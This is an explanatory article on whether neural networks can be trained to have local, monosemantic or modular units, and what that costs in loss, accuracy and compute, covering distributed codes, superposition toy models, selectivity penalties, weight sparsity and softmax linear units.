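# Training neural networks for local and modular representations, and what it costs in predictive performance

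## Local, distributed and modular representations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers tuned on examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Ordinary training tends to produce a *distributed representation*, in which each concept, such as a cat in a photograph or the fact that a sentence is in French, is spread across many of the network's internal units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. In a *local representation*, one unit, or a small known set of units, represents the concept and little else. A *modular* network has parts that each do their own job and interact little with the others. Local and modular networks would be easier to understand and repair. Whether training can produce them without making their predictions noticeably worse is hard to settle, partly because "locality" refers to several different properties and partly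 because there is more than one way to measure how much worse the predictions are.

### Units, weights and loss

A *unit* (or neuron) is one number that the network computes from each input. Its value on a given input is its activation. Units are arranged in layers. To compute a unit, the network multiplies each value from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

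Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each prediction, measured in *nats*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats to about 13.5%. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens.

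Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Attention layers move information between tokens, feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, and both read from the stream and add their results back into it. The stream at any depth is therefore a running sum of everything earlier layers added, which is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For the purposes of locality, a transformer's units are the entries of the hidden layer inside each feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity, and not the entries of the residual stream.

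### Two codes for four objects

Suppose a network has to register which of four objects is in a picture, using units that are either on (1) or off (0).

| Object | Four units, one each | Two units in combination |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

The four-unit code is local. If the car unit is on, the picture shows a car, and cutting that unit's outgoing connections makes the network ignore cars. The two-unit code doesn't let us identify or remove a category through a single unit. Its right-hand unit is on for both cats and cars, so switching it off would make the network treat cats as dogs and cars as trucks.

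The two-unit code has more capacity than a local code. With *n* on-off units, a local code can represent *n* objects, while a code that uses combinations can represent 2ⁿ. For twenty units, that is 20 objects compared with 1,048,576. This advantage holds only when objects appear one at a time. A picture with both a dog and a car would switch on both units, which is the code for a cat. A local code avoids this confusion because the cat has its own unit.

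The left-hand unit is also on for both animals and off for both vehicles. Anything the network learns through that unit's connections will apply to both cats and dogs, so similar things share what the network learns about them. Whether a representation is local or distributed depends on the concepts chosen for comparison. The two-unit code is distributed with respect to the four objects, but the left-hand unit is local with respect to the concept "animal".

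Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the classic case for distributed codes in *Distributed Representations*. They granted that a local code, with one unit per entity, is easy to understand and implement, but favoured distributed codes on grounds of sharing and capacity. In their example of sharing, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the pattern of units for chimpanzees. The pattern for gorillas contains many of the same units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the connections from the units common to all apes, and liking onions remains linked to the units specific to chimpanzees. In a local code, the chimpanzee unit's connections can change without affecting the gorilla unit, so generalization needs a separate mechanism.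 This isolation is useful for correcting one fact without changing related ones.

In their capacity argument, each unit switches on when a dot falls inside its own circular zone of a plane, and accuracy is measured by the number of different activity patterns that appear as the dot moves along a line. With small zones that do not overlap, which is a local code, accuracy grows only as the square root of the number of units. With large overlapping zones, which they called coarse coding, accuracy is proportional to *nr*, where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the radius of a zone. For a feature with *k* dimensions, it is proportional to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies accuracy by 32. Larger zones make each unit less specific but the code more accurate, because the combination of active units is far more specific than any one of them.

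According to Hinton and colleagues, coarse coding works only when few features are present at once and neighbouring features have similar effects on the rest of the network. If features are so dense that the units of a local code would be on about half the time, coarse coding can only make matters worse. The first condition is probably easy to meet in language, where most of the concepts a model might need are absent from any given sentence.

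They also objected that learning a new concept in a local code requires a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Among a million units, each randomly connected to ten thousand others, the chance that even one of them connects to all of a particular six is one in a million. This objection is weaker for the feed-forward layers of a transformer, where every unit receives every input.

### The localist manifesto and the replies

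According to *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025), cognitive scientists traditionally treated local and distributed codes as incompatible, with local codes allowing direct inspection and manipulation and distributed codes allowing generalization. The best-known defence of local codes is Page's (2000) "localist manifesto", *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, which argued that psychologists who build network models of the mind had underrated such codes. Page did not reject distributed codes, and counted a model as localist if it contained local representations of the entities under study, whatever else it contained.

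*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017) restates the definition: a model is localist about words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds *maximally* to it. This is weaker than it sounds, because the unit may also respond less strongly to similar words. Such a unit can carry a good deal of information about things it does not stand for.

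A record of neural activity may not reveal whether the code that produced it is localist or distributed. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive cells in the monkey brain and found that the number of faces one could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of cells. They concluded that the code was distributed. Page reproduced the same pattern by simulating a network built to be localist, using data from 110 photographs of faces. In Page's example, a cell for one's great-aunt also helps to tell one's grandmother from a professional wrestler, because it responds more to the face that resembles the great-aunt's. Plaut and McClelland (2010), who favour distributed codes, raised the same difficulty, noting that the word "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue" in a localist model of reading.

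Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected to Page's practice of deciding in advance that units should correspond to meaningful things. They preferred to let learning find whatever code suits the task. By their account, standard training produces dense, overlapping codes when similar inputs call for similar outputs, as in reading English words, and much sparser codes when the pairing is arbitrary, as in putting names to faces. They added that this was not particularly well documented. They also held that sparse distributed codes scale far better than strictly local ones. If they are right, a training method that requires local codes everywhere suits the task in some domains and conflicts with it in others, and a single figure for the loss in predictive performance would hide the difference.

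The debate over local and distributed representations was not settled. Bowers (2017), in *Grandmother cells and localist representations*, reported that the vast majority of neuroscientists still dismissed single-cell codes, despite a growing literature on highly selective units in artificial networks. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks to sort 500-bit patterns into classes and counted the hidden units whose activations for one class did not overlap with their activations for all the others. Such units usually made up between 0 and 10% of the hidden layer, although nothing in the training was designed to produce them.

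### Locality, sparsity, modularity and disentanglement

A representation is local when individual units correspond to named concepts. Researchers who want interpretable networks often train for some other property, hoping that locality will follow.

*Activation sparsity* means that few units are active on a given input. It does not guarantee locality. If each of 1,000 objects is assigned its own random set of five units out of a hundred, only 5% of the units are active for any one object, but each unit is active for about fifty objects. Locality does not guarantee sparsity either, since a unit that is active whenever the text is in English may be perfectly local and almost always active.

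*Modularity of connections* is a property of the weights. A network could have one half for pictures and one half for sound, with no connections between them, while every concept within a half involved every unit in that half. Removing the sound half would be simple, but removing the sound of a particular voice would be no easier than in a network without modules. Hinton and colleagues thought the brain was like this and called it "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A layer can also have one unit per concept without having modular connections, since each unit can connect to every unit in the next layer.

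A *disentangled* representation has a separate component for each factor that varies independently in the data, such as an object's colour or its shape, so that one can change while the others stay the same. Four units that each stand for one of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles form a local code for coloured shapes, but the code is not disentangled, because no component stands for colour. A representation can also be disentangled but not local, if its components do not correspond to individual units.

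### A direction without a unit

Take two numbers inside a network, *u* and *v*, and two concepts. Let *q* be 1 when the text is inside a quotation and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be 1 when the text is in French. The simplest code sets *u* = *q* and *v* = *f*. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

*u* = (*q* − *f*)/√2  and  *v* = (*q* + *f*)/√2.

An English quotation gives *u* = 0.71 and *v* = 0.71. French text outside a quotation gives −0.71 and 0.71, and a French quotation gives 0 and 1.41. Both numbers now depend on both concepts, which makes them *polysemantic*. Under the simplest code, each number was *monosemantic*, meaning it depended on only one concept. The concepts can still be recovered exactly, using *q* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *f* = (*v* − *u*)/√2. Each concept has its own direction in the plane, at right angles to the other's, but neither direction lies along the *u* or *v* axis.

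The difference matters when someone intervenes on the network. Ablating *v* (setting it to zero) changes the recovered value of *q* to (*q* − *f*)/2, so the quotation signal falls by half and the French signal is mixed in with its sign reversed. Subtracting the direction for quotations instead leaves French untouched. A concept without its own unit can therefore still be edited cleanly if its direction is known.

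Whether a single axis is worth studying depends on where in the network it lies. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by weighted sums, so in theory one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to compensate, and get the same behaviour. Individual entries of the stream should therefore have no special meaning. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some entries do stand out in practice, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the axes matter by design, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this a privileged basis, and note that features (the properties a network itself represents,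 whether or not people have names for them) can align with the units there but need not.

Whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on the choice of concepts. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) describes a toy network that sorts points by quadrant, and counts a unit that computes ReLU(*x*) as monosemantic and one that computes ReLU(*x* + *y*) as polysemantic. If the features that matter lay along rotated axes, the labels would be swapped, even with the same weights. Bleher concludes that the meanings always come from the people who study the network.

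With rotation, a network represents no more features than it has units. A network in *superposition* represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap and tolerating some interference between them. Bereska and Gavves list both rotation and superposition among the proposed explanations of polysemantic units, along with redundancy encouraged by noise during training. A local code could in principle represent rotated features with the same number of units, but if features are in superposition, the network needs more units to give each feature its own, or else it has to do without some features.

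*Post-hoc localization* does not change training, so it can find only the structure that ordinary training produced. Researchers look for where a trained network represents a concept by comparing activations on inputs with and without the concept, by ablating units, or by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to pick out directions. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applies the simplest version to TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predictions from tables. Knauer and Rodner gave the model emergency-department records and scored every unit against every category of diagnosis. Most units were not selective for any category. The highest selectivity was 0.73, on a scale where 1 would mean an association with one category and no other, and the best pairing of unit and category reached statistical significance in two of four tasks.

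### Why people want locality

Local representations have several intended uses, each with somewhat different requirements. *Reading* a network, or explaining a prediction from a few active units, requires that each unit carry little besides its own concept. *Monitoring* a model in use, for example by watching a unit that signals a request for help with a weapon, requires that the unit respond whenever its concept is present, but copies of the concept elsewhere in the network do no harm. *Removing* knowledge requires that no copies remain outside the deleted units, because the model could still use them. *Editing* one fact requires that the change leave related facts intact, which it does not in Hinton's example of the apes.

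*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) includes an earlier statement of the problem among its more than 200 research questions. Question 99 is how to design training objectives that give a model an incentive to use known, specific abstractions. Question 101 is how to train large-scale models so that the concepts they use are naturally understandable to humans. Both questions stem from problems with existing methods. Much early work interpreted single neurons on the presumption that neurons specialize, but later work found that they often do not. Attempts to change a model's behaviour by editing its internals had also had limited success by 2024.

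The agenda also contains a reason for caution about question 101. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, uses concepts absent from human play, and expert players struggled to learn those that conflicted with their own ideas of good play. A network restricted to concepts with human names might have to give up such unfamiliar concepts, and the loss would be largest where the network was better than people.

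### Three ways to count a loss of performance

A claim that locality "costs nothing" or "costs a lot" can refer to any of three quantities.

The most direct measure of lost predictive performance is the rise in loss at equal size. Researchers train a constrained network and an ordinary one with the same number of weights on the same data, then compare their losses in nats per token. If the constrained model's loss is 0.05 nats higher, it gives the correct token about 5% less probability on (geometric) average. The measure is sensitive, but it doesn't identify which abilities suffered.

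Benchmark accuracy is closer to what users notice, but it is a much coarser measure. If a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points, so a real decline of one point can easily go undetected. Finding "no loss of accuracy" on a small or easy test is weak evidence that the loss in nats is zero.

A third measure is the extra compute that the constrained model needs to reach the same loss as the ordinary one, and developers who pay for training care most about this. A compute multiplier of 2 means that the constrained model needs twice as much training compute. A very small gap in loss, measured in nats, can correspond to a large multiplier, because for big models each further reduction in loss takes a lot of compute.

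Which of these looks bad depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With only two units, a code that uses one unit per object can represent only two of the four objects. If the code must represent all four, it can do so without error but needs four units instead of two. Comparisons of real networks have the same ambiguity, because a researcher may match total weights, nonzero weights, training data, training compute or running time. A network with 99% of its weights at zero compares poorly with a dense network of the same dimensions, which has a hundred times as many nonzero weights. It compares much better with a dense network that has the same number of nonzero weights, but that comparison leaves out the memory and time the zeros take up on hardware built for dense arithmetic.

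Bereska and Gavves argue that polysemantic units may be desirable for capabilities because they let a model represent more concepts with limited compute, which makes training more efficient. This is a reason to expect some loss of performance from training for local representations.

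## The view that locality must cost accuracy

The main reason to expect local representations to hurt predictions is that any network has fewer units than there are useful features. Most features are absent from most inputs, and when features are this rare, letting them share units leads to smaller errors than giving the most useful ones a unit each and dropping the rest. If this is right, ordinary training will tend to make features share units because doing so lowers the loss, and preventing this will either raise the loss or require a wider network.

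The claims about number and rarity are easiest to believe for language. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A separate unit for each such person would be inactive almost all the time. The claim about errors is arithmetic and can be checked with a very small network.

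### Two features and one hidden number

Suppose a network has to copy two features from its input to its output through a single hidden number, *h*. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability *p* and absent (value 0) otherwise.

A local code uses the hidden number for one feature, so *h* = *x*₁. The network reconstructs that feature perfectly. It has no information about the other feature, so its best output is the constant *p*. This output is off by 1 − *p* when the feature is present and by *p* when it is absent, so the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

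An overlapping code gives the features opposite signs, so *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The network computes its two outputs as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). Both outputs are correct when only one feature is present (*h* is 1 or −1) or neither is (*h* is 0). The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and both outputs are 0 instead of 1. This happens with probability *p*² and adds an error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is 2*p*².

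Sharing is better when 2*p*² is less than *p*(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is below 1/3.

| Probability of each feature | Error with one feature dropped | Error with a shared number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

If each feature appears in one input in a hundred, dropping a feature causes about fifty times as much error as sharing, and at one in a million it causes about 500,000 times as much. The result depends on the ReLU. Without it, an input containing only the first feature would produce −1 for the second, and the network would make an error almost every time either feature appeared.

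Whether sharing is better than dropping the second feature depends on the feature's importance as well as its rarity. If an error on the second feature counts only *I* times as much as an error on the first, with *I* below 1, then dropping it gives a loss of *Ip*(1 − *p*) and sharing gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*². Sharing gives the lower loss only when *p* is below *I*/(1 + 2*I*). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this threshold is 1/12.

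A second hidden number removes the error, since each feature can then have its own. A local code therefore needs more width to be accurate. With a thousand features at *p* = 0.01 and 500 hidden numbers, a local code drops half the features and has an expected error of 4.95, while having pairs of features share a hidden number reduces the error to 0.1. With 1,000 hidden numbers, a local code has no error.

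### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied the same problem with *n* features and *m* hidden numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. Each feature *x*ᵢ is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features and then tries to recover them:

*h* = *Wx*  and  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

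Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimize the average of Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The column *W*ᵢ of *W* is feature *i*'s direction among the hidden numbers. In the two-feature example, *W* is the row (1, −1) and *b* is zero.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)².

Representing a feature by giving its direction a length of 1 removes its term from the sum on the left. Letting two directions overlap adds to the sum on the right, which measures interference. In this linear network it is never worth representing more features than there are hidden numbers. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference without adding error when a single feature is active, and a slightly negative constant *b* does the same for small positive interference. The remaining error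 from interference comes from inputs with several active features, which become rare as sparsity rises.

Networks were trained to represent five features of unequal importance using two hidden numbers. When the features were dense, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, they arranged four features in two opposite pairs and ignored the least important. At 90%, they represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity for two features sharing one number, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, sharing the number, and dedicating it to one feature.

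Studying polysemantic units requires a hidden layer with a privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues built a second model with a hidden layer of 40 ReLU units. The model must output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which takes two units per feature if features do not share units. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every unit served a single feature. At 10%, a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the units for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

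These experiments confirm that overlap improves performance when features are numerous and sparse, and that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues built both properties into their synthetic data, so the experiments can't show that real data have them. The researchers also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the choice as a budgeting problem. They defined the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension devoted to it:

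*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, a feature that the network ignores has 0, and each of the two features in the example above has 1/2. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, giving a little more capacity to any of the features that share dimensions must reduce the loss by the same amount, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would reduce it further. A feature gets a full dimension if added capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount all the way up to 1, and it gets no capacity if even the first addition would reduce the loss by less.

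For a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few squaring units, the exact solution for dividing dimensions among features depends on their kurtosis *k*, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. If *k* is 3 or less, every feature gets a full dimension or none. If *k* is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2*λ*/(*k* − 1) and *λ*, where *λ* is a threshold set by the total budget. For a feature that is present with probability *p* and then takes a uniformly random value on either side of zero, *k* is 1.8/*p*, so no features share when *p* is 0.6 or more. The most important feature that shares is only 1.3 times as important as the least important one at *p* = 0.5, but about 90 times as important at *p* = 0.01.

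On this account, the accuracy lost by forbidding overlap comes from features of moderate importance. The most important features already have a dimension each, so reserving a place for a few of them should reduce accuracy very little. But rotating the representation doesn't change each feature's capacity, so a feature with a full dimension can still be spread across many units.

### Superposition and the effect of width

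A local code also seems to gain less from extra width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at each training step. With strong decay, the model represented only the most frequent features. Reversing the decay, so that it pulled the length of each feature's vector towards 1, produced strong superposition, in which the model represented all the features and their vectors overlapped.

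With weak superposition, the loss was close to the value predicted by adding up the frequencies of the missing features. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, and features far outnumber the *m* dimensions, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency distributions, because when many directions crowd into *m* dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/*m*.

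Word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α near 1. With α = 1.2, for example, reducing the loss tenfold requires ten times the width with strong superposition and 100,000 times the width without it. If real networks behaved like this, the disadvantage of doing without superposition would grow as models grew.

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and a loss that fell roughly as 1/*m*. This agreement with the toy model is suggestive, but they compared ordinary models of different sizes, all of which have superposition, and did not train a language model without it. The toy model leaves out the transformer's layers. Its *m* corresponds to the width of the residual stream, and a transformer could in principle keep overlapping features there and still have monosemantic units in its feed-forward layers.

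Interference is visible in at least one trained transformer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model, with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers, as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection can only increase the loss, and it is hard to explain except as a side effect of squeezing so many connections through 256 numbers.

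Removing the 70% of direct connections with the least effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters. This fits the idea that superposition lets a small network approximate a larger, sparser one, although the researchers suspect that a better choice of features would reduce the count.

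### Rewarding and penalizing selective units

The theory predicts that pushing a network towards local units will make it less accurate, and researchers can test this directly in image classifiers. Earlier studies mostly ablated selective units in trained networks, with conflicting results. Ablation is a poor test because it removes a unit that the network has learned to rely on, and other units may hold the same information. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed how networks were trained instead of ablating units afterwards.

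They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image. If *a* is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and *b* its average activation for all the other classes, its selectivity is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average selectivity of all units to the training loss, as either a penalty or a reward, and left out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

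Penalizing selectivity improved accuracy for ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. At the best setting, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its original level. ResNet20, a smaller network trained on the ten-class CIFAR10 dataset, lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network and at every strength tested. For ResNet18, a strong reward reduced accuracy to about 25%.

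A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its representation so that class information lay along directions other than the units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in general rather than just moving it away from the units.

This is good evidence that forcing units to specialize in *classes* harms an image classifier, but weaker evidence about locality in general. A unit that responds to wheels is local to the concept "wheel", but it has low class selectivity because cars, trucks and bicycles all activate it, so rewarding class selectivity discourages it. The capacity argument doesn't explain the CIFAR10 result well, since that network has far more units than the ten classes need. A more likely cause is the loss of sharing that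 Hinton and colleagues warned of, where units tied to single classes cannot represent the parts and textures that several classes share. However, Leavitt and Morcos found similar effects when they applied the penalty or reward to only the last three layers, where units for whole classes seem most natural. They studied only convolutional networks that classify images, and cautioned that their findings might not apply to other tasks.

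### Polysemantic units without a shortage

Polysemantic units appear even when units are plentiful, so some steps towards locality at a fixed width may not reduce accuracy. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features that a fixed random projection had compressed into 64 input numbers. About eight features were active at a time. The hidden layer had 1,024 units, twice the number of features.

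Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same loss but represented features very differently. Low rates produced many polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and four had nearly monosemantic units. The monosemantic units had negative biases (constants added before the nonlinearity), so they did not respond to weak signals from unrelated features.

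Jermyn and colleagues then produced this outcome deliberately. They started every unit with a bias of about −1, which kept it inactive, and let the biases drift slowly upwards until the units began to activate. They switched the drift off for the second half of training so that the final network was minimizing the ordinary loss. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had a comparable loss.

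The effect on the loss depended on width:

| Hidden units (for 512 features) | Loss of the more monosemantic network |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no measurable difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

The effect changes sign once there are more units than features, much as the capacity argument predicts. The experiment is therefore consistent with locality having a cost at fixed width, but it shows that ordinary training can leave a network polysemantic for no benefit. In a related task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

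This result has two limits. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 units that responded to most of the features, one more than the number of input dimensions. And monosemantic units almost disappeared when features became so common that a typical input contained about twice as many features as dimensions. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, common features get their own units. The results differ because Jermyn and colleagues compressed the features before the network received them, which makes exact recovery impossible when too many are active at once.

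Some unnecessary polysemanticity may also arise by chance. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that random initial weights can align a unit with several concepts, even when the network has enough capacity to represent them separately. Removing this kind of polysemanticity should not raise the loss.

### When specialized units help learning

The capacity argument covers what a network can store but not how many examples it needs to learn. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies clustered data in which a different property of the input determines the right answer in each cluster. A network that treats all inputs alike must track all of these properties at once, while a network with specialized units can recognize the cluster and use only the property that matters there.

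Ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units learned to do this without any cluster labels. In one experiment with 50 clusters, about 22% of the active ReLU units specialized, meaning that their weights aligned with a single cluster. Nearly all of these drew more than half of their total squared activation from that cluster. With ReGLU units, which are gated units that multiply one weighted sum by another, 75% of the active units specialized. Almost none would have done so by chance. But specialized units were not always monosemantic. In another experiment, with 25 clusters, only about two thirds of the specialized ReLU units responded mainly to their own cluster.

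Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialization can reduce the number of training examples needed. In a simplified version of the problem with *K* clusters, the best-fitting network of limited weight size approaches the correct answer with a number of examples that grows only polynomially in *K*. The proof constructs specialized units that handle each cluster separately. A standard kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, fails with any fixed polynomial number of examples. So does the Recursive Feature Machine, which also learns which directions of the input matter, but uses the same directions for all inputs.

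These results contradict the strong claim that specialized units are always a handicap. In data with this structure, ordinary training moves towards specialization because it helps. The theorem does not show that local codes beat distributed ones, since neither of the rival methods is a neural network with a distributed code. It also does not apply to the network that training finds. A separate theorem covers training and shows that units starting from very small random weights each align with a single cluster early on. The experiments also had ample width, with 4,096 units for 50 clusters.

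### Width and compute

The capacity argument proves that, if sparse features outnumber units, a local code has a higher loss than the best overlapping code of the same width. It does not establish how much higher the loss would be in a real language model, because that depends on how many useful features there are, how rare they are and how much each contributes to the loss, and the toy models assume values for all three. The argument also assumes that superposition explains the polysemantic units of real networks, an explanation some critics think is wrong.

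Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition from a network without widening it would make its predictions much worse. Penalizing the sum of the hidden activations removed superposition from their toy networks but raised the loss. They guessed that a network with *n* units and superposition performs about as well as a monosemantic network with *kn* units, for some *k* that could be large. A standard feed-forward layer with *k* times as many units needs *k* times as much arithmetic, so matching performance without superposition could take much more compute.

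A wider layer does not always need more arithmetic, however. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the units of a layer form separate blocks, and the model runs only a few blocks for each token. Units that deal with German text can stay switched off while the model reads French. Such a model can have many times more units for a similar amount of arithmetic, although it must still store all of their weights. Elhage and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which only active units require arithmetic. A polysemantic unit that responds to ten rare features would then need about as much arithmetic as ten monosemantic units that each respond to one, and the separate units would avoid interference. Their preliminary calculations suggested that superposition is not optimal in this case, though it becomes as good as dedicated units in the limit.

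Real hardware is far from that extreme. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by removing connections at random before training, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same compute. Random removal is a crude method. Weight-sparse transformers are a more careful attempt to reduce the compute needed for width, because the few connections they keep are selected during training.

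## Training for sparse activations and sparse connections

If a local code needs more units than a distributed one because its concepts share fewer of them, an obvious remedy is to make the network very wide and limit how much of it is used in any one computation. The limit can apply to activations, so that only a few units are active on each input, or to weights, so that each unit has only a few connections. Either limit discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units. For example, a network that can use only eight units per token can hardly use five of them to represent the concept of a quotation, and a unit that reads only four numbers cannot pick up a concept spread over forty.

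This is the best argument for making the units themselves local, since nobody has to list the concepts in advance. But sparse activations do not guarantee local units, so experiments are needed to determine whether sparse training produces readable units and how much it reduces predictive performance.

### Activation, circuit and weight sparsity

The short note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the developers of weight-sparse transformers, distinguishes three properties. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features, and weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if we treat the network's units and the entries of its residual stream as the features.

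Suppose 1,000 units feed into 1,000 others through a million weights. If only ten units in each layer are active for a given token, explaining that token's prediction involves at most 100 of the connections. But another ten units will be active for the next token, so a general account of what one unit responds to still requires reading all 1,000 of its incoming weights. Some of those may be interference, like the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny language model described earlier. If only 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, each unit has ten incoming connections on average, and a person can read them all without having a particular input in mind. According to the note, the main attraction of weight sparsity is that the interactions are certain to be sparse and free of interference weights. However, such models take a great deal of compute to train.

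### Softmax linear units

An early attempt to get local units changed little more than the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*),  where softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

Here *x* is the whole list of sums in the hidden layer. The softmax turns this list into shares that add up to 1, with the largest entries taking most of the total, so raising one unit's entry shrinks the other units' shares. As vectors, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The feature that lies on one unit here keeps almost all of its size, while the feature spread evenly over four units loses three quarters. Strong units also suppress weak ones, so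 (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

On its own, SoLU seemed to make units much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss of performance was greater for larger models. The capacity argument predicts this result. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, and the loss of performance disappeared. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each one and divides by the list's standard deviation. From one layer up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), models with the new design performed like ordinary models at most 5% larger or smaller, a difference of about 0.01 nats in most cases.

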